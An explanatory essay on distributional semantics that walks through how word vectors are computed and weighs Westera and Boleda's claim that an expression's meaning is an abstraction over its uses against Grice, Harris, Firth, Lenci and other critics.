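# Is the meaning of an expression an abstraction over all its uses?

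## Expression meaning, speaker meaning and how uses become a vector

Distributional semantics represents the meanings of words by recording how people use them. A program goes through a large body of text (a corpus), notes the contexts in which each word occurs, and condenses them into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. In 1954, before such programs existed, the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that similarity of meaning goes with similarity of distribution, where an expression's distribution is the whole pattern of contexts in which it occurs. Linguists now call this the distributional hypothesis.

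Harris and his British contemporary J. R. Firth worked by hand. According to Boleda's *Distributional Semantics* (2026), automatic methods first appeared in document search and reached cognitive science and computational linguistics around 1990. Neural networks took over much of the work in the 2010s, and today's large language models still have something like a list of word vectors at their lowest layer. The vectors match human behaviour in some detail. They put "cord" near "string" and far from "smile", as people do, and they reproduce the finding that people respond faster to "doctor" if they have just read "hospital".

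Such a vector could be a convenient stand-in for a word's meaning, or it could be the meaning itself. In *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, Westera and Boleda (2019) defended the "strong" view, on which the meaning of an expression is an abstraction over its uses. On the "weak" view, the abstraction is only part of the meaning, or only evidence about it. To judge between these views, we need to know which kind of meaning is in question and what the arithmetic does to the uses that go into the vector.

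### Two kinds of meaning

English uses the verb "to mean" for both words and people, while Dutch uses *betekenen* for sentences and *bedoelen* for speakers. In philosophy, the distinction goes back chiefly to Paul Grice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), he separated what a sentence means in general, apart from any use of it, from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which he thought depended on the speaker's intentions. Speaker meaning doesn't require words. A driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night means that the other car's lights are off. She intends the other driver to believe this, and to believe it partly because he recognises that she intends him to.

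Westera and Boleda illustrate the gap between expression meaning and speaker meaning with the sentence "The red cat is chasing a mouse", which speakers can use to mean very different things. One speaker may use "the red cat" for a cat with red hair, which is closer to orange, and another for a cat painted red. The mouse may be an animal or a computer device. In the right setting, the whole sentence could describe a red car driving behind a motorbike.

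Still, a speaker cannot mean just anything by it and hope to be understood. What the expression can convey is limited by its expression meaning, or standing meaning, which Westera and Boleda describe as a (relatively) context-invariant starting point for interpretation. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the limits must be tight enough to make uttering the sentence an effective way of getting the intended message across. The expression meaning of "red cat" must therefore be loose enough to allow for both the painted cat and the ginger one, yet tight enough that a hearer can work out which animal is meant with only the situation to help.

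Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, lists three levels in Grice's scheme: what a sentence means, what the speaker said by uttering it, and what the speaker meant. If a driver says that she is low on petrol and her passenger answers that there is a station around the corner, he conveys that the station is open, although he has not said so and could take it back by adding that he doesn't know whether it is. By contrast, the choice between a painted cat and a ginger one seems to bear on what the speaker said. Westera and Boleda use only two levels, so they count everything that depends on the occasion as speaker meaning.

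The other complication concerns the order of explanation. In *Utterer's Meaning, Sentence-Meaning, and Word-Meaning*, Grice (1968) took speaker meaning as basic and hoped to derive the other kinds of meaning from it. He explained the meaning of a sentence through persistent patterns in what speakers mean by it. This sounds close to an abstraction over uses, but the patterns are patterns of intention, and a program that reads a corpus has only the words.

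### Counting neighbours

The simplest kind of distributional model counts how often words occur together. Whoever builds it first defines "together", usually with a context window of, say, four words to the left and four to the right. The program then goes through the corpus and keeps a table with a row for each word it is describing and a column for each possible neighbour. When it reaches "cat" in "The red cat is chasing a mouse", it adds one to the "cat" row under "red", "chasing" and "mouse". It may skip "the", "is" and "a" because they occur near almost every word. After the program has gone through the whole corpus, each row of counts is a vector for its word.

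Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, give a toy table with three words and three neighbours:

| | "paws" | "bark" | "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |

Each row fixes a point in a space of three dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. The standard measure of how alike two rows are is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

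$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the rows column by column and adds up the products. For "dog" and "cat" that gives 50×48 + 77×4 + 3×2 = 2714. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. Each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is about 91.9 for "dog" and 48.2 for "cat". The cosine is therefore about 0.61. The same calculation gives 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". A cosine of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, and because counts are never negative, a cosine of 0 means the words have no neighbours in common. Without this division by the lengths, common words would look similar to everything, because they have large counts with everything.

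Real word counts show the same pattern. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use Wikipedia counts of how often words occur near "pie", "data" and "computer". The cosine similarity is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

Individual uses are lost when the counts are added up. The 77 in the table means that "bark" occurred near "dog" 77 times, but nobody can recover the 77 passages from it or tell whether "paws" also occurred in any of them. If one person says "The red cat is chasing a mouse" of a ginger cat and another says it of a painted one, the two utterances add the same counts to the same cells. What the speakers meant affects the counts only if neighbouring words indicate it, for instance if "paint" occurs within the window. Some models define context more broadly and include images or sound, but most work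 with text.

The width of the window also changes the result. Jurafsky and Martin report that with two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. With five words, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". A narrow window favours words of the same kind, while a wide one favours words on the same topic. Lenci (2018), in *Distributional Models of Word Meaning*, notes that no theoretical principle determines the best width; researchers choose it by trial. So one corpus yields many abstractions over the same uses, and a defender of the strong view needs to explain which of them is the meaning.

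### Weighting and compressing the table

Raw counts give too much credit to neighbours that occur everywhere. Most count models therefore replace them with a measure of surprise, pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$ actually occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)=\log_2\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)\,P(c)}$$

Here $P(w,c)$ is the share of all counted pairs that consist of $w$ and $c$, $P(w)$ is the share that contain $w$, and $P(c)$ is the share that contain $c$. The result is zero if the two occur together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often. Negative values are unreliable for rare words, so the common variant, positive PMI, sets all negative values to zero. In Lenci's example, "bike" occurs 12 times near "get" and 6 times near "ride". After weighting, "get" has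 a value of 0, because it also occurs often near "car" and "dog", and "ride" has a value of 1.79.

The toy table shows that the weighting determines which regularities the vectors record. "Dog" occurs 50 times near "paws", but given how frequent both words are in the table, chance would predict about 53. The PMI is therefore slightly negative, and positive PMI turns it into zero. "Dog" keeps only "bark", "cat" only "paws" and "bird" only "wing", so the cosine between any two of them drops to 0. This happens because the table is so small. In a table with thousands of columns, "dog" and "cat" would still share many other neighbours, such as "vet" and "fur".

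A full-sized table is unwieldy because it has tens of thousands of columns, filled mostly with zeros. It also treats every neighbour as unrelated to the others, so if one word occurs near "car" and another near "automobile", this adds nothing to their measured similarity. Dimensionality reduction addresses both problems. It replaces columns that vary together with a smaller number of new columns, each a blend of many old ones. The usual procedure, singular value decomposition, finds the blend that accounts for the most variation in the table, then the blend that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The modeller keeps the first few hundred (Lenci gives 100 to 300 as typical) and discards the rest. The new columns no longer correspond to particular neighbours, and it is usually hard to say what any one of them represents.

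The toy counts illustrate this. Three columns allow three blends, and the weakest accounts for about a tenth of the total (measured in squared counts). Discarding it raises the cosine of "dog" and "cat" from 0.61 to about 0.96. Rebuilding the table from the other two blends gives a count of roughly 25 for "cat" near "bark", instead of 4. The compressed table keeps the contrast between four-legged and winged things but loses the fact that cats don't bark. With 300 dimensions, the losses are of the same type but far subtler. The defence of the procedure, as Lenci explains it, is that corpus counts are noisy and hide a more abstract structure, which compression brings out. The algebra cannot determine whether a given detail was noise or part of the word's meaning.

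### Predicting neighbours

Since 2013 many researchers have obtained their vectors by prediction, most famously with the software package word2vec. One of its two procedures predicts a missing word from the words around it. The network Grindrod and colleagues describe has an input layer with one unit for each word in the vocabulary (perhaps 10,000), a middle layer of perhaps 300 units, and an output layer that again has one unit per word. Each input unit is connected to all 300 middle units, and after training, the strengths of those 300 connections are the word's vector.

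The other procedure, skip-gram, goes from a word to its neighbours. On the example sentence it would adjust the vector for "cat" so as to make "red" and "chasing" more probable as neighbours than words drawn at random, such as "democracy". Jurafsky and Martin set out the steps. Every word starts with random numbers, in two versions: a vector $w$ for its appearances as the target and a vector $c$ for its appearances as a neighbour. The program reads a stretch of text, takes the pairs that really occur in it, and makes up false pairs by combining the target with random words. For any pair it computes the probability that the pair is real:

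$$P(\text{real}\mid w,c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\cdot w}}$$

The larger the product $c\cdot w$, the closer the probability is to 1. The program then adjusts the numbers in the vectors to raise this probability for the real pairs and lower it for the false ones. If "jam" occurs next to "apricot", the vector for "apricot" moves a little towards the neighbour vector for "jam". The size of the move is proportional to one minus the probability, so an unexpected neighbour moves the vector further than an expected one. The program then goes on to the next pair. The modeller uses the predictions only to adjust the vectors, and keeps the vectors.

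The individual uses are lost here in much the same way, although there is no table of counts and no separate compression step. Each use moves the vector slightly, thousands of these moves add up, and the final position doesn't record which passage contributed what. In fact, *Speech and Language Processing* cites a proof that word2vec implicitly works on a count table with PMI weighting. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) builds on a later result of the same kind, which shows that such models learn only from how often pairs of words occur together, and that their vectors recover the strongest patterns in a table that is approximately the PMI table. How much detail survives depends on how many numbers the vector has. In the analysis in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), a vector with $d$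 numbers holds the top $d$ patterns, and raising $d$ adds progressively finer ones. Lenci also reports that once researchers tune the count models carefully, tests with people's judgements show no significant difference between the two families. Westera and Boleda accordingly mean their argument to cover both.

Both families also produce static vectors, which represent all of a word's occurrences with one list of numbers, even though many words have more than one sense. In polysemy, one word has several related senses, such as "book" for the object and for the text. In homonymy, unrelated meanings share one form, such as the two meanings of "bank".

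A program that sorts its text by spelling puts passages about rodents and passages about computer equipment into the same row for "mouse". *Distributional Semantics and Linguistic Theory* (Boleda, 2020) calls a word's vector "an abstraction over all its contexts of use". The vector for "mouse" therefore combines information about the animal and the device. Combining it with the vector for "ran" or "broke" can make one or the other more prominent, which is roughly what a starting point for interpretation should allow.

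## What the strong view claims: correlation, cause or identity

People who say that meaning comes from use may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that distribution correlates with meaning, so a linguist can estimate how close two words are in meaning from how similar their contexts are. A stronger claim is that the contexts in which people encounter a word help cause the meaning they have in mind for it. The strongest is that a word's meaning is identical to an abstraction over its distribution.

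Temperature illustrates correlation, cause and identity. The height of the mercury in a thermometer correlates with it, a flame causes it to rise, and in a gas it is roughly the average energy of the molecules' motion. Someone can accept the first two claims without believing in molecules. Likewise, if word vectors predict people's judgements of similarity, that directly supports a correlation between the vectors and meaning, but it supports an identity only with further argument. The height of the mercury also predicts when people will feel hot, and it isn't temperature.

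Causation could run in either direction. Boleda treats meaning as the cause in her 2020 review, where she writes that similar meaning results in similar distribution and that distributional semantics infers similarity of meaning from similarity of distribution. A psychologist who thinks that children learn words from their contexts treats distribution as the cause. Both could be right if contexts shape the meaning a child learns for a word and that meaning then guides how the child uses it.

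### Harris and the correlation

Harris wanted a procedure to identify the units of a language, beginning with its speech sounds, without relying on meaning. In a 1951 footnote, quoted in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008), he answered the objection that such a procedure must rely on meaning at some point. He presumed that any two morphemes (the smallest meaningful units) with different meanings would also differ somewhere in distribution.

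In 1954 he turned this into a matter of degree. "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" share nearly all their environments, so they are synonyms. "Oculist" and "lawyer" share only some, and the difference in meaning corresponds roughly to the difference in environments. In his words, "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". He also knew that one environment can fit two meanings. *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) quotes his example "bumped into a pole", which people can say after a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

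Some readers think Harris comes much closer to claiming an identity. Brunila and LaViolette, following the linguist Bruce Nevin, take him to hold that linguistic form constitutes the meanings of language and doesn't merely correlate with them. Their reading draws on his later argument that linguists can describe language only from within language, because any symbols they introduce must be defined in ordinary words. Lenci and Sahlgren (2023), in *Distributional Semantics*, add that, for Harris, the information in language therefore cannot encode some earlier mental representation.

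But this argument is about what linguists can describe, and it leaves open whether a word's meaning contains more than that. Harris's own wording also stops short of identity. In 1991 he called a word's characteristic partners "an indicator, and indeed a measure, of meaning", but wrote of their "approximate conformity" to it, and something that conforms to meaning only approximately cannot be identical with it. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, quotes a plainer remark from the 1954 essay, that we cannot fully define a morpheme's meaning on the basis of the words it occurs with.

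Harris never formulated the distributional hypothesis as such. Lenci and Sahlgren trace one of the first explicit mentions of "distributional semantics" to Paul Garvin in 1962, who assumed that units with certain similarities of meaning also share certain similarities of environment. In 1965 Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough tested this correlation by measuring the proportion of words shared by the contexts of two synonyms. Linguists then largely lost interest, as Noam Chomsky's generative grammar turned their attention to the competence of an ideal speaker. When vector models became popular in the 1990s, their builders generally cited neither Harris nor Firth, according to Brunila and LaViolette. Citations of both men multiplied after word2vec. Harris's and Firth's theories are therefore a poor guide to what the vectors represent, and the two men also disagreed with each other.

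### Identity with one kind of meaning

One of Harris's contemporaries, the American linguist Martin Joos, did make an identity claim. In 1950 he wrote that "the linguist's meaning of a morpheme" is by definition the set of conditional probabilities of the morpheme occurring, given each of the others. Joos was defining a technical notion for linguists, so his claim doesn't settle what ordinary speakers know. He also identified meaning with the full set of probabilities and said nothing about abstracting from it.

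Firth restricted the claim in another way, by treating collocation as only part of a word's meaning. His line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" comes from his 1957 essay in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*, where it follows the examples "You silly ass!" and "Don't be such an ass!" He then says that one of the meanings of "ass" is its habitual collocation with words such as "silly", but warns readers not to confuse collocation with the whole conceptual meaning. Similarly, "They are milking the cows" indicates part of the meaning of "cows" and separates it from "tigresses", which doesn't usually occur with "milking".

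Firth wanted linguists to split meaning into levels, including collocation, sound, grammar and the "context of situation", which covers the participants, the objects around them and the effect of what they say. He called collocation an abstraction, so on that level he comes close to Westera and Boleda, but on meaning as a whole he holds what they call the weak view. He would also have seen little value in the causal claim about minds, because he thought appeals to unobservable mental events only made language more mysterious.

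Firth cites Wittgenstein for the idea that the meaning of words lies in their use, but the Language Log blog post *Back to Bacon* points out that the passages Firth cites deal with more general questions about meaning. Distributional semanticists like to quote section 43 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where Wittgenstein writes that "the meaning of a word is its use in the language". He offers this as a definition for a large class of cases, "though not for all". Boleda's slides for a talk in April 2020 omit the qualification and place the sentence beside the claim that meaning is an abstraction over uses.

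Even without the qualification, the two aren't equivalent. A word's use includes what people do with it, such as insulting or warning someone, and a table of neighbouring words records this only indirectly. Wittgenstein doesn't mention abstraction here either. Lenci and Sahlgren read him as correcting the mistaken idea that a word means something by naming it, and they doubt that he was offering a theory. The strong view can therefore take a general outlook from the remark, but not an argument for the identity.

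Before Westera and Boleda, Sahlgren made the most explicit claim of identity, in a 2008 paper. He starts from the usual correlation and ends by calling distributional representations "full-blown accounts of linguistic meaning". To get from one to the other, he draws on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, for whom a word's value in the language system consists only in its differences from other words. French "mouton" and English "sheep" may apply to the same animals, but their values differ because English also has "mutton". On this account, words are related in two ways. Some occur together, like "hermetically" and "sealed", and some can replace each other, like "good" and "bad" before "news". Distributional models record exactly these relations. Sahlgren concludes that the objection that the models leave out the world is irrelevant, because structuralists recognise no meaning within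 language beyond these relations.

The conclusion follows only for what Sahlgren calls the meanings "in the text", as opposed to those in our heads or out in the world. In his own example, he built a model from ten million words of school-level English, using stretches of about 150 words as contexts. The nearest neighbours of "knife" included "cut" and "blade", but also "Noni" and "Nimuk", a boy and his dog in a story in which a knife plays a key role. These neighbours reflect the text fairly, but it is absurd to treat the two names as part of the standing meaning that English speakers rely on when they hear "knife". Westera and Boleda need an abstraction that can serve as a starting point for interpretation, so they cannot simply borrow Sahlgren's argument.

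### From contexts to minds

The causal claim has a separate history in psychology. Miller and Charles (1991), in *Contextual correlates of semantic similarity*, proposed that people learn how to use words by observing how others use them. In their account, repeated encounters with a word leave a "contextual representation", which they describe as "some abstraction or generalization derived from the contexts that have been encountered". This representation is an abstract mental structure that characterises a class of contexts, rather than a stored context.

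This sounds very much like the strong view, but it identifies a person's representation of a word with an abstraction, and that abstraction is richer than a vector computed from text. Miller and Charles allow the contexts to include the situation as well as the neighbouring words, and the representation covers all the "syntactic, semantic, pragmatic and stylistic conditions" on using the word. Because the abstraction already contains semantic conditions, it cannot show that meaning reduces to something simpler.

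Their evidence also fell short of their proposal. They took pairs of nouns ranging from very similar to very different in meaning, had people rate the similarity, and used a sorting task to measure how well people could tell the nouns' sentence contexts apart. The closer the meanings, the harder it was to tell the contexts apart, and the relation was linear in two separate collections of sentences. This correlation would arise whether contexts had shaped what the words meant to people or those meanings had determined which contexts suited the words.

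To separate the two, an experimenter has to change the contexts. In two experiments reported in *Testing the Distributional Hypothesis*, McDonald and Ramscar varied the contexts in which people met invented words and words they barely knew, and people's similarity judgements changed as a result. An invented word has no earlier meaning that could have determined its contexts, so the influence here must run from context to judgement.

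Boleda's slides include a textbook example in which "ongchoi" is delicious sautéed with garlic, is superb over rice, and has leaves that go with salty sauces. Because spinach and chard occur in similar sentences, most readers will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green vegetable. The contexts caused the guess, but the guess is about a plant. Someone who doubts that meaning is identical to an abstraction over uses can say that the contexts were clues from which the reader worked out the meaning.

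### Lenci's two hypotheses and the step beyond them

The labels "weak" and "strong" come from Lenci's 2008 paper. He starts with a neutral claim that the degree of similarity in meaning between two expressions is a function of the similarity of the contexts in which they can appear, then distinguishes two interpretations of it.

Lenci's weak hypothesis is a method for studying meaning. It holds that a word's meaning, "whatever this might be", determines which contexts the word occurs in, so researchers can learn about the meaning by inspecting the contexts. Lenci compares meaning to a latent variable, a hidden quantity that accounts for the data. In an example from Boleda's slides, English allows both "John broke the vase" and "The vase broke". It allows "John minced the meat" but not "The meat minced". The linguist Beth Levin sorts verbs into classes by such patterns, then looks for the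 shared element of meaning that explains each class.

Lenci's strong hypothesis is a causal claim about the mind, that encounters with a word in different contexts form the mental representation of its meaning. He cites experiments by Luca Onnis and colleagues on verbs such as "cause", which tends to occur with bad events such as damage. They found that such tendencies affect how people process sentences. But Lenci says only that contexts determine meaning "at least in part", and he ends by proposing a division of labour between linguistic experience and experience of the world.

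Westera and Boleda credit Lenci with the strong view, but the view they state differs from his. They also describe the weak view in two ways, and neither quite matches his version.

| | "Weak" | "Strong" |
|---|---|---|
| Lenci | Meaning shapes distribution, so distribution is evidence about meaning | Distribution helps to shape the meanings people have in mind |
| Westera and Boleda | The abstraction only correlates with meaning, or is only part of what determines it | The abstraction is the meaning |

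Lenci's strong hypothesis is almost the same as the second version of Westera and Boleda's weak view, and Lenci holds both without contradiction.

The difference between cause and identity affects what counts as evidence for or against each claim. McDonald and Ramscar's result supports Lenci's strong hypothesis, but Westera and Boleda's opponents can accept it too. Marco Baroni and Lenci found in 2008 that distributional models had trouble with an object's parts and its typical colour, such as the yellow of bananas. This is not a problem for Lenci's hypothesis, because people can learn the colour by looking. Someone who defends the identity claim has to say that yellowness is not part of what "banana" means, or that a better record of the word's uses would include it. Westera and Boleda give the first kind of reply about reference and truth, which they assign to speaker meaning.

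The identity also seems to conflict with the idea that meaning explains distribution. If the meaning of "mince" is an abstraction over its uses, it can hardly explain why those uses occurred. Westera and Boleda remark that past uses of a word constrain how a speaker can use it now, which suggests an answer. The meaning at any moment would be an abstraction over earlier uses and would help to explain later ones. This works for an established word, but something else, presumably what the speakers intended, must explain its first uses.

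The accounts also differ on whose uses count. Lenci's hypothesis concerns the contexts an individual has encountered. Westera and Boleda speak of a linguistic community, but they allow a version restricted to the uses one person experienced while learning. An abstraction over a community's uses need not exist in anyone's head, so experiments on individuals provide less direct evidence about it.

Later formulations have mostly stayed with correlation and cause. Lenci and Sahlgren's book gives the hypothesis as "Lexemes with similar linguistic contexts have similar meanings", where a lexeme is a word considered apart from its inflections. Its summary of the field adds a cognitive hypothesis about "the role of language usage in shaping meaning". Neither wording amounts to an identity. Boleda's slides keep the identity as the "strong version", but the "weak version" has changed again and is now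 only that representations of meaning are learnt, graded and have many dimensions. Someone who rejected the identity could agree to that. In her 2026 encyclopedia entry on distributional semantics, Boleda writes that the models' success suggests people acquire "a significant portion" of their semantic knowledge from patterns of co-occurrence, and that how this fits into an overall theory of meaning "is still unknown". This need not be a retraction, since an encyclopedia entry has to represent a whole field.

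### What "domain-independent" means

Westera and Boleda add that the abstraction relies on "(mostly) domain-independent mechanisms", such as principal components analysis and neural networks. A "domain" here is a kind of material that a mind or program might handle, like language, vision or music. Principal components analysis, a close relative of the singular value decomposition described earlier, works the same way whether the table lists words against neighbouring words or shoppers against groceries. Lenci mentions models from 2008 that applied much the same techniques to the co-occurrence of words with image features.

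In computational linguistics, "domain" often means a subject area such as law or medicine, so the term can be misread here. The procedure is general, but the vectors it produces depend heavily on what the texts are about. In a corpus of biology papers, "culture" will often occur near "cells", and in a corpus of newspaper reviews, near "art". Harris called the language of a specialised field a "sublanguage" and studied the one used in immunology. Sahlgren says that an entirely different set of data yields an entirely different model.

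The word "mostly" also matters, because before any general procedure can start, somebody has to decide what counts as a word, what counts as a context and whether to skip words like "the". Some modellers go further and use grammatical relations as contexts, so that "dog" as the subject of "bite" counts separately from "dog" as its object. This puts knowledge of grammar into the table before the abstraction begins. Lenci points out that such models are compatible with the idea that innate knowledge of syntax guides children in learning from distribution. A defender of the strong view can accept this help in preparing the uses, as long as the meaning is still an abstraction over them. But the more such help the procedure needs, the weaker the claim that a general mechanism for finding regularities is enough.

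## The philosophical argument for identity and the objections to it

Westera and Boleda do not offer a proof that meaning is an abstraction over uses. They argue that the view is attractive and that its rivals fail, and they deny that the facts it seems to leave out are facts about expression meaning. Their positive case has four premises:

1. What an expression means depends at least partly on how speakers use it.
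2. The simplest theory that respects this dependence equates the meaning with an abstraction over the uses, and a simpler theory is preferable if it fits the facts.
3. Other routes from uses to a meaning fail. No list of senses covers all the uses of a word, no definition captures what they have in common, and a word's stereotypical use isn't its meaning.
4. A word's vector models a concept of that word, and hearers must start from such a concept to interpret the word, which is the job of expression meaning.

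### Parsimony

Hardly anyone disputes that use matters to meaning. In Westera and Boleda's example, "cat" means what it does partly because speakers have used it to refer to cats, to describe things that resemble cats and to insult people. But this leaves open what the meaning is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) distinguishes semantic theories, which describe the information a word encodes, from foundational theories, which describe the facts that gave the word this meaning. A semantic theory might say that "bachelor" encodes the concept of an adult unmarried male, while a foundational theory might describe how speakers coordinated with each other. Use could fully explain how a word got its meaning without being what the word encodes. Similarly, a banknote is worth ten pounds because of how people treat it, but its value isn't a summary of their past transactions.

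Westera and Boleda rely on parsimony to close this gap. If a community often uses "cat" to refer to cats, that is enough to explain why a speaker can do so today, and they see no need to also assume that the word itself refers to cats. The abstraction also requires little machinery specific to language.

But simplicity can decide only between theories that cover the same facts. Westera and Boleda accept this. They ask for the least presumptive approach compatible with the facts a theory of expression meaning should account for, so the argument depends on which facts those are. Most formal semanticists would include the fact that "Felix is a cat" entails "Felix is an animal", and they wouldn't count simplicity in favor of a theory that misses it. Westera and Boleda would say the theory doesn't have to account for that fact, because in their view speakers, not words, refer. *What are the Goals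 of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) advises readers who disagree with its conclusions to start by looking at its goals. That advice applies here too, because the two camps disagree about what a theory of expression meaning is for.

Westera and Boleda must also explain, in a theory of speaker meaning, whatever they remove from the meaning of the word. They can fairly answer that everyone needs such a theory, since a hearer can't tell from the words "red cat" alone whether the cat is ginger or painted. But their proposal makes the overall theory simpler only if getting from a vector to what the speaker meant is no harder than getting there from a concept of cats.

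As with Wittgenstein's remark about use, what people do with a word is different from the words that surround it. According to *Context-theoretic Semantics for Natural Language* (2020), knowing a word's use seems to require knowing why someone would use it, given the effect it will have, whereas knowing its contexts only lets us list the situations in which it is appropriate. Meaning very plausibly depends on what people do with a word, but the software summarises only the word's contexts.

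Westera and Boleda can reply that contexts needn't be textual. They allow images, audio and in principle anywhere someone may encounter a word, and they expect better results the more closely the data resemble a language learner's experience. The strong view then remains tenable as a claim about an ideal abstraction, but vectors computed from text alone only approximate the meanings of words. And if the ideal record of uses includes what speakers were trying to do, somebody has to work out those aims before abstracting over the uses.

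### Which abstraction?

The same uses yield many different abstractions, so saying only that meaning is an abstraction over use doesn't tell us which one it is. It is a bit like saying that the price of a house is a function of its features without giving the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) says that an explanation of meaning needs a principle that leads from the underlying facts to the meanings. Without one, we could match the facts to meanings "in any old way".

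The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a version of this objection against vector theories of meaning long before word2vec. Two words may be close together in a space with a certain number of dimensions and far apart in a space with one more, so it is unclear which space determines whether they are similar in meaning. Grindrod and colleagues answer that the right number of dimensions is an empirical matter. A circle needs two dimensions, and a third adds nothing. The cloud of words also has some shape, and researchers can find out how many dimensions it needs by measuring how well models perform, for example on GLUE, a collection of language tests.

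Westera and Boleda can't simply adopt this answer, because GLUE includes tests of whether one sentence entails another. They hold that entailment is not part of expression meaning, and they think adjusting vectors to capture entailment makes them worse models of expression meaning, even if the vectors are useful. They expect vectors to improve as the training task demands a more human-like understanding of language. But when people use language, they mostly work out what speakers mean, so success at such tasks is indirect evidence about what words mean.

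Grindrod and colleagues have another answer. On what they call the differential view, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, not in the numbers that make up its vector. Rotating all the vectors in a space together about the origin changes their coordinates but leaves the cosines between them the same. If a word has the same 100 nearest neighbours in two spaces, that is reason to think that both spaces represent it similarly, even if they have different numbers of dimensions. *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) likewise holds that a single vector has no significance outside its model. So a defender of the strong view should identify the meaning of "cat" with a position in a network of similarities.

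This solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates but not that of window width, because a wider window changed the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", and so the relations themselves. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes practitioners as treating meaning as something that all semantic spaces represent "to a greater or lesser extent". That is sensible, but it sounds closer to the weak view. If several abstractions can represent a word's meaning more or less well, the meaning must be distinct from at least most of them. A defender of the identity could say that the meaning is whatever the better abstractions converge on, but would then have to show that they do converge, and define "better" without appealing to a meaning that is already there.

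### Elimination

The claim that no list of senses covers all uses rests largely on evidence from dictionary-making. Wittgenstein claimed that no definition covers them either. He observed that the things people call games share no single feature and are related more like members of a family. A formal semanticist might respond with a looser definition that leaves slots for the context to fill. The meaning of "big", for instance, could contain a slot for a standard of comparison, so that the same animal is big for a mouse and small for a pet. The philosopher Kent Bach objected that expressions leave so much open, in so many ways, that each meaning would be one big empty slot.

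Westera and Boleda conclude that all the uses of an expression have nothing in common except that they are uses of that expression. They infer that its meaning must reflect all of them. This doesn't follow, because even if the uses share only the word, a hearer's starting point could reflect the well-established uses and ignore the rest.

An account that appeals to "all uses" must also say what counts as a use. Stephen Schiffer imagined a soprano who warms up by singing "gaseous" ten times in a row. Katzav (2004) argues in *Horwich on Meaning and Use* that she isn't really using the word, because she isn't expressing its meaning. The same goes for someone who says that the word "house" is printed in bold. Westera and Boleda can't exclude these cases on Katzav's grounds, because they derive the meaning from the uses. They would have to include them and assume that a few odd occurrences make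 no noticeable difference among millions of ordinary ones, which is probably true.

Schiffer, Jonathan Bennett and Scott Soames are associated with a rival account that selects among uses. On this account, an expression means what a stereotypical speaker in a stereotypical context would mean by it. Westera and Boleda acknowledge that this fits people's intuitions about meaning well. But they side with Bach, who argued that such intuitions are about what speakers typically convey. Their example is "Jack and Jill got married". A stereotypical speaker would use it to convey that Jack and Jill married each other. If that were what the sentence meant, adding "to each other" would be redundant, and adding "to their respective childhood friends" would be contradictory. Yet people can add either phrase naturally.

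A reviewer objected that this argument applies the notions of redundancy and contradiction to expression meanings. Westera and Boleda concede in a footnote that these notions don't apply there in their strict logical senses, but argue that the notions would apply if expression meanings were stereotypical speaker meanings. So they assume their opponents' theory for the sake of argument and try to derive an absurd result from it.

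That is a fair way to argue, but the longer sentence contradicts itself only if its meaning contains the meaning of the shorter one. A defender of the stereotypical-use account could apply the account to the longer sentence as a whole. Its stereotypical use conveys, without contradiction, that Jack and Jill each married someone else. Westera and Boleda could rule this out by insisting that the meanings of expressions are built from the meanings of their parts, but they leave open how far this is true. They would do better to ask how the account covers sentences that nobody has used before.

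Their other objection seems stronger. To define the stereotypical use as the most frequent type of use, we would first have to sort uses into types we can count, which the makers of sense lists cannot do. Imagining the sentence without any context doesn't help either, because an empty context is itself an unusual context.

An abstraction over all uses has the advantage that nobody has to sort them. Presumably most of the couples who "got married" in a corpus married each other, so the abstraction will lean towards that reading without excluding the one on which they married other people. Since frequent uses contribute most to a vector, the strong view is closer to the stereotypical-use account than Westera and Boleda suggest.

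An argument by elimination works only if the list of rivals is complete. This list omits the exemplar model, which stores individual uses and combines them only when a word has to be interpreted. That model also begins with use, and it requires no list of senses, definition or stereotype. The list also omits Paul Horwich's theory, which treats meaning as the regularity underlying a word's uses.

### A concept of the word

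Westera and Boleda argue that the vector for "cat" models a concept of the word, which they write as THEWORDCAT, rather than the concept of a cat, because the vector is an abstraction over occurrences of the word. The concept CAT, which includes fur, four legs and a tendency to meow, would be an abstraction over cats. THEWORDCAT includes the knowledge that "cat" is a common noun, rhymes with "bat" and belongs to no particular register (such as slang or formal speech), as well as knowledge of how speakers tend to use it. Adding pictures of cats to the contexts wouldn't change what the vector models, because the model would still track where the word occurs.

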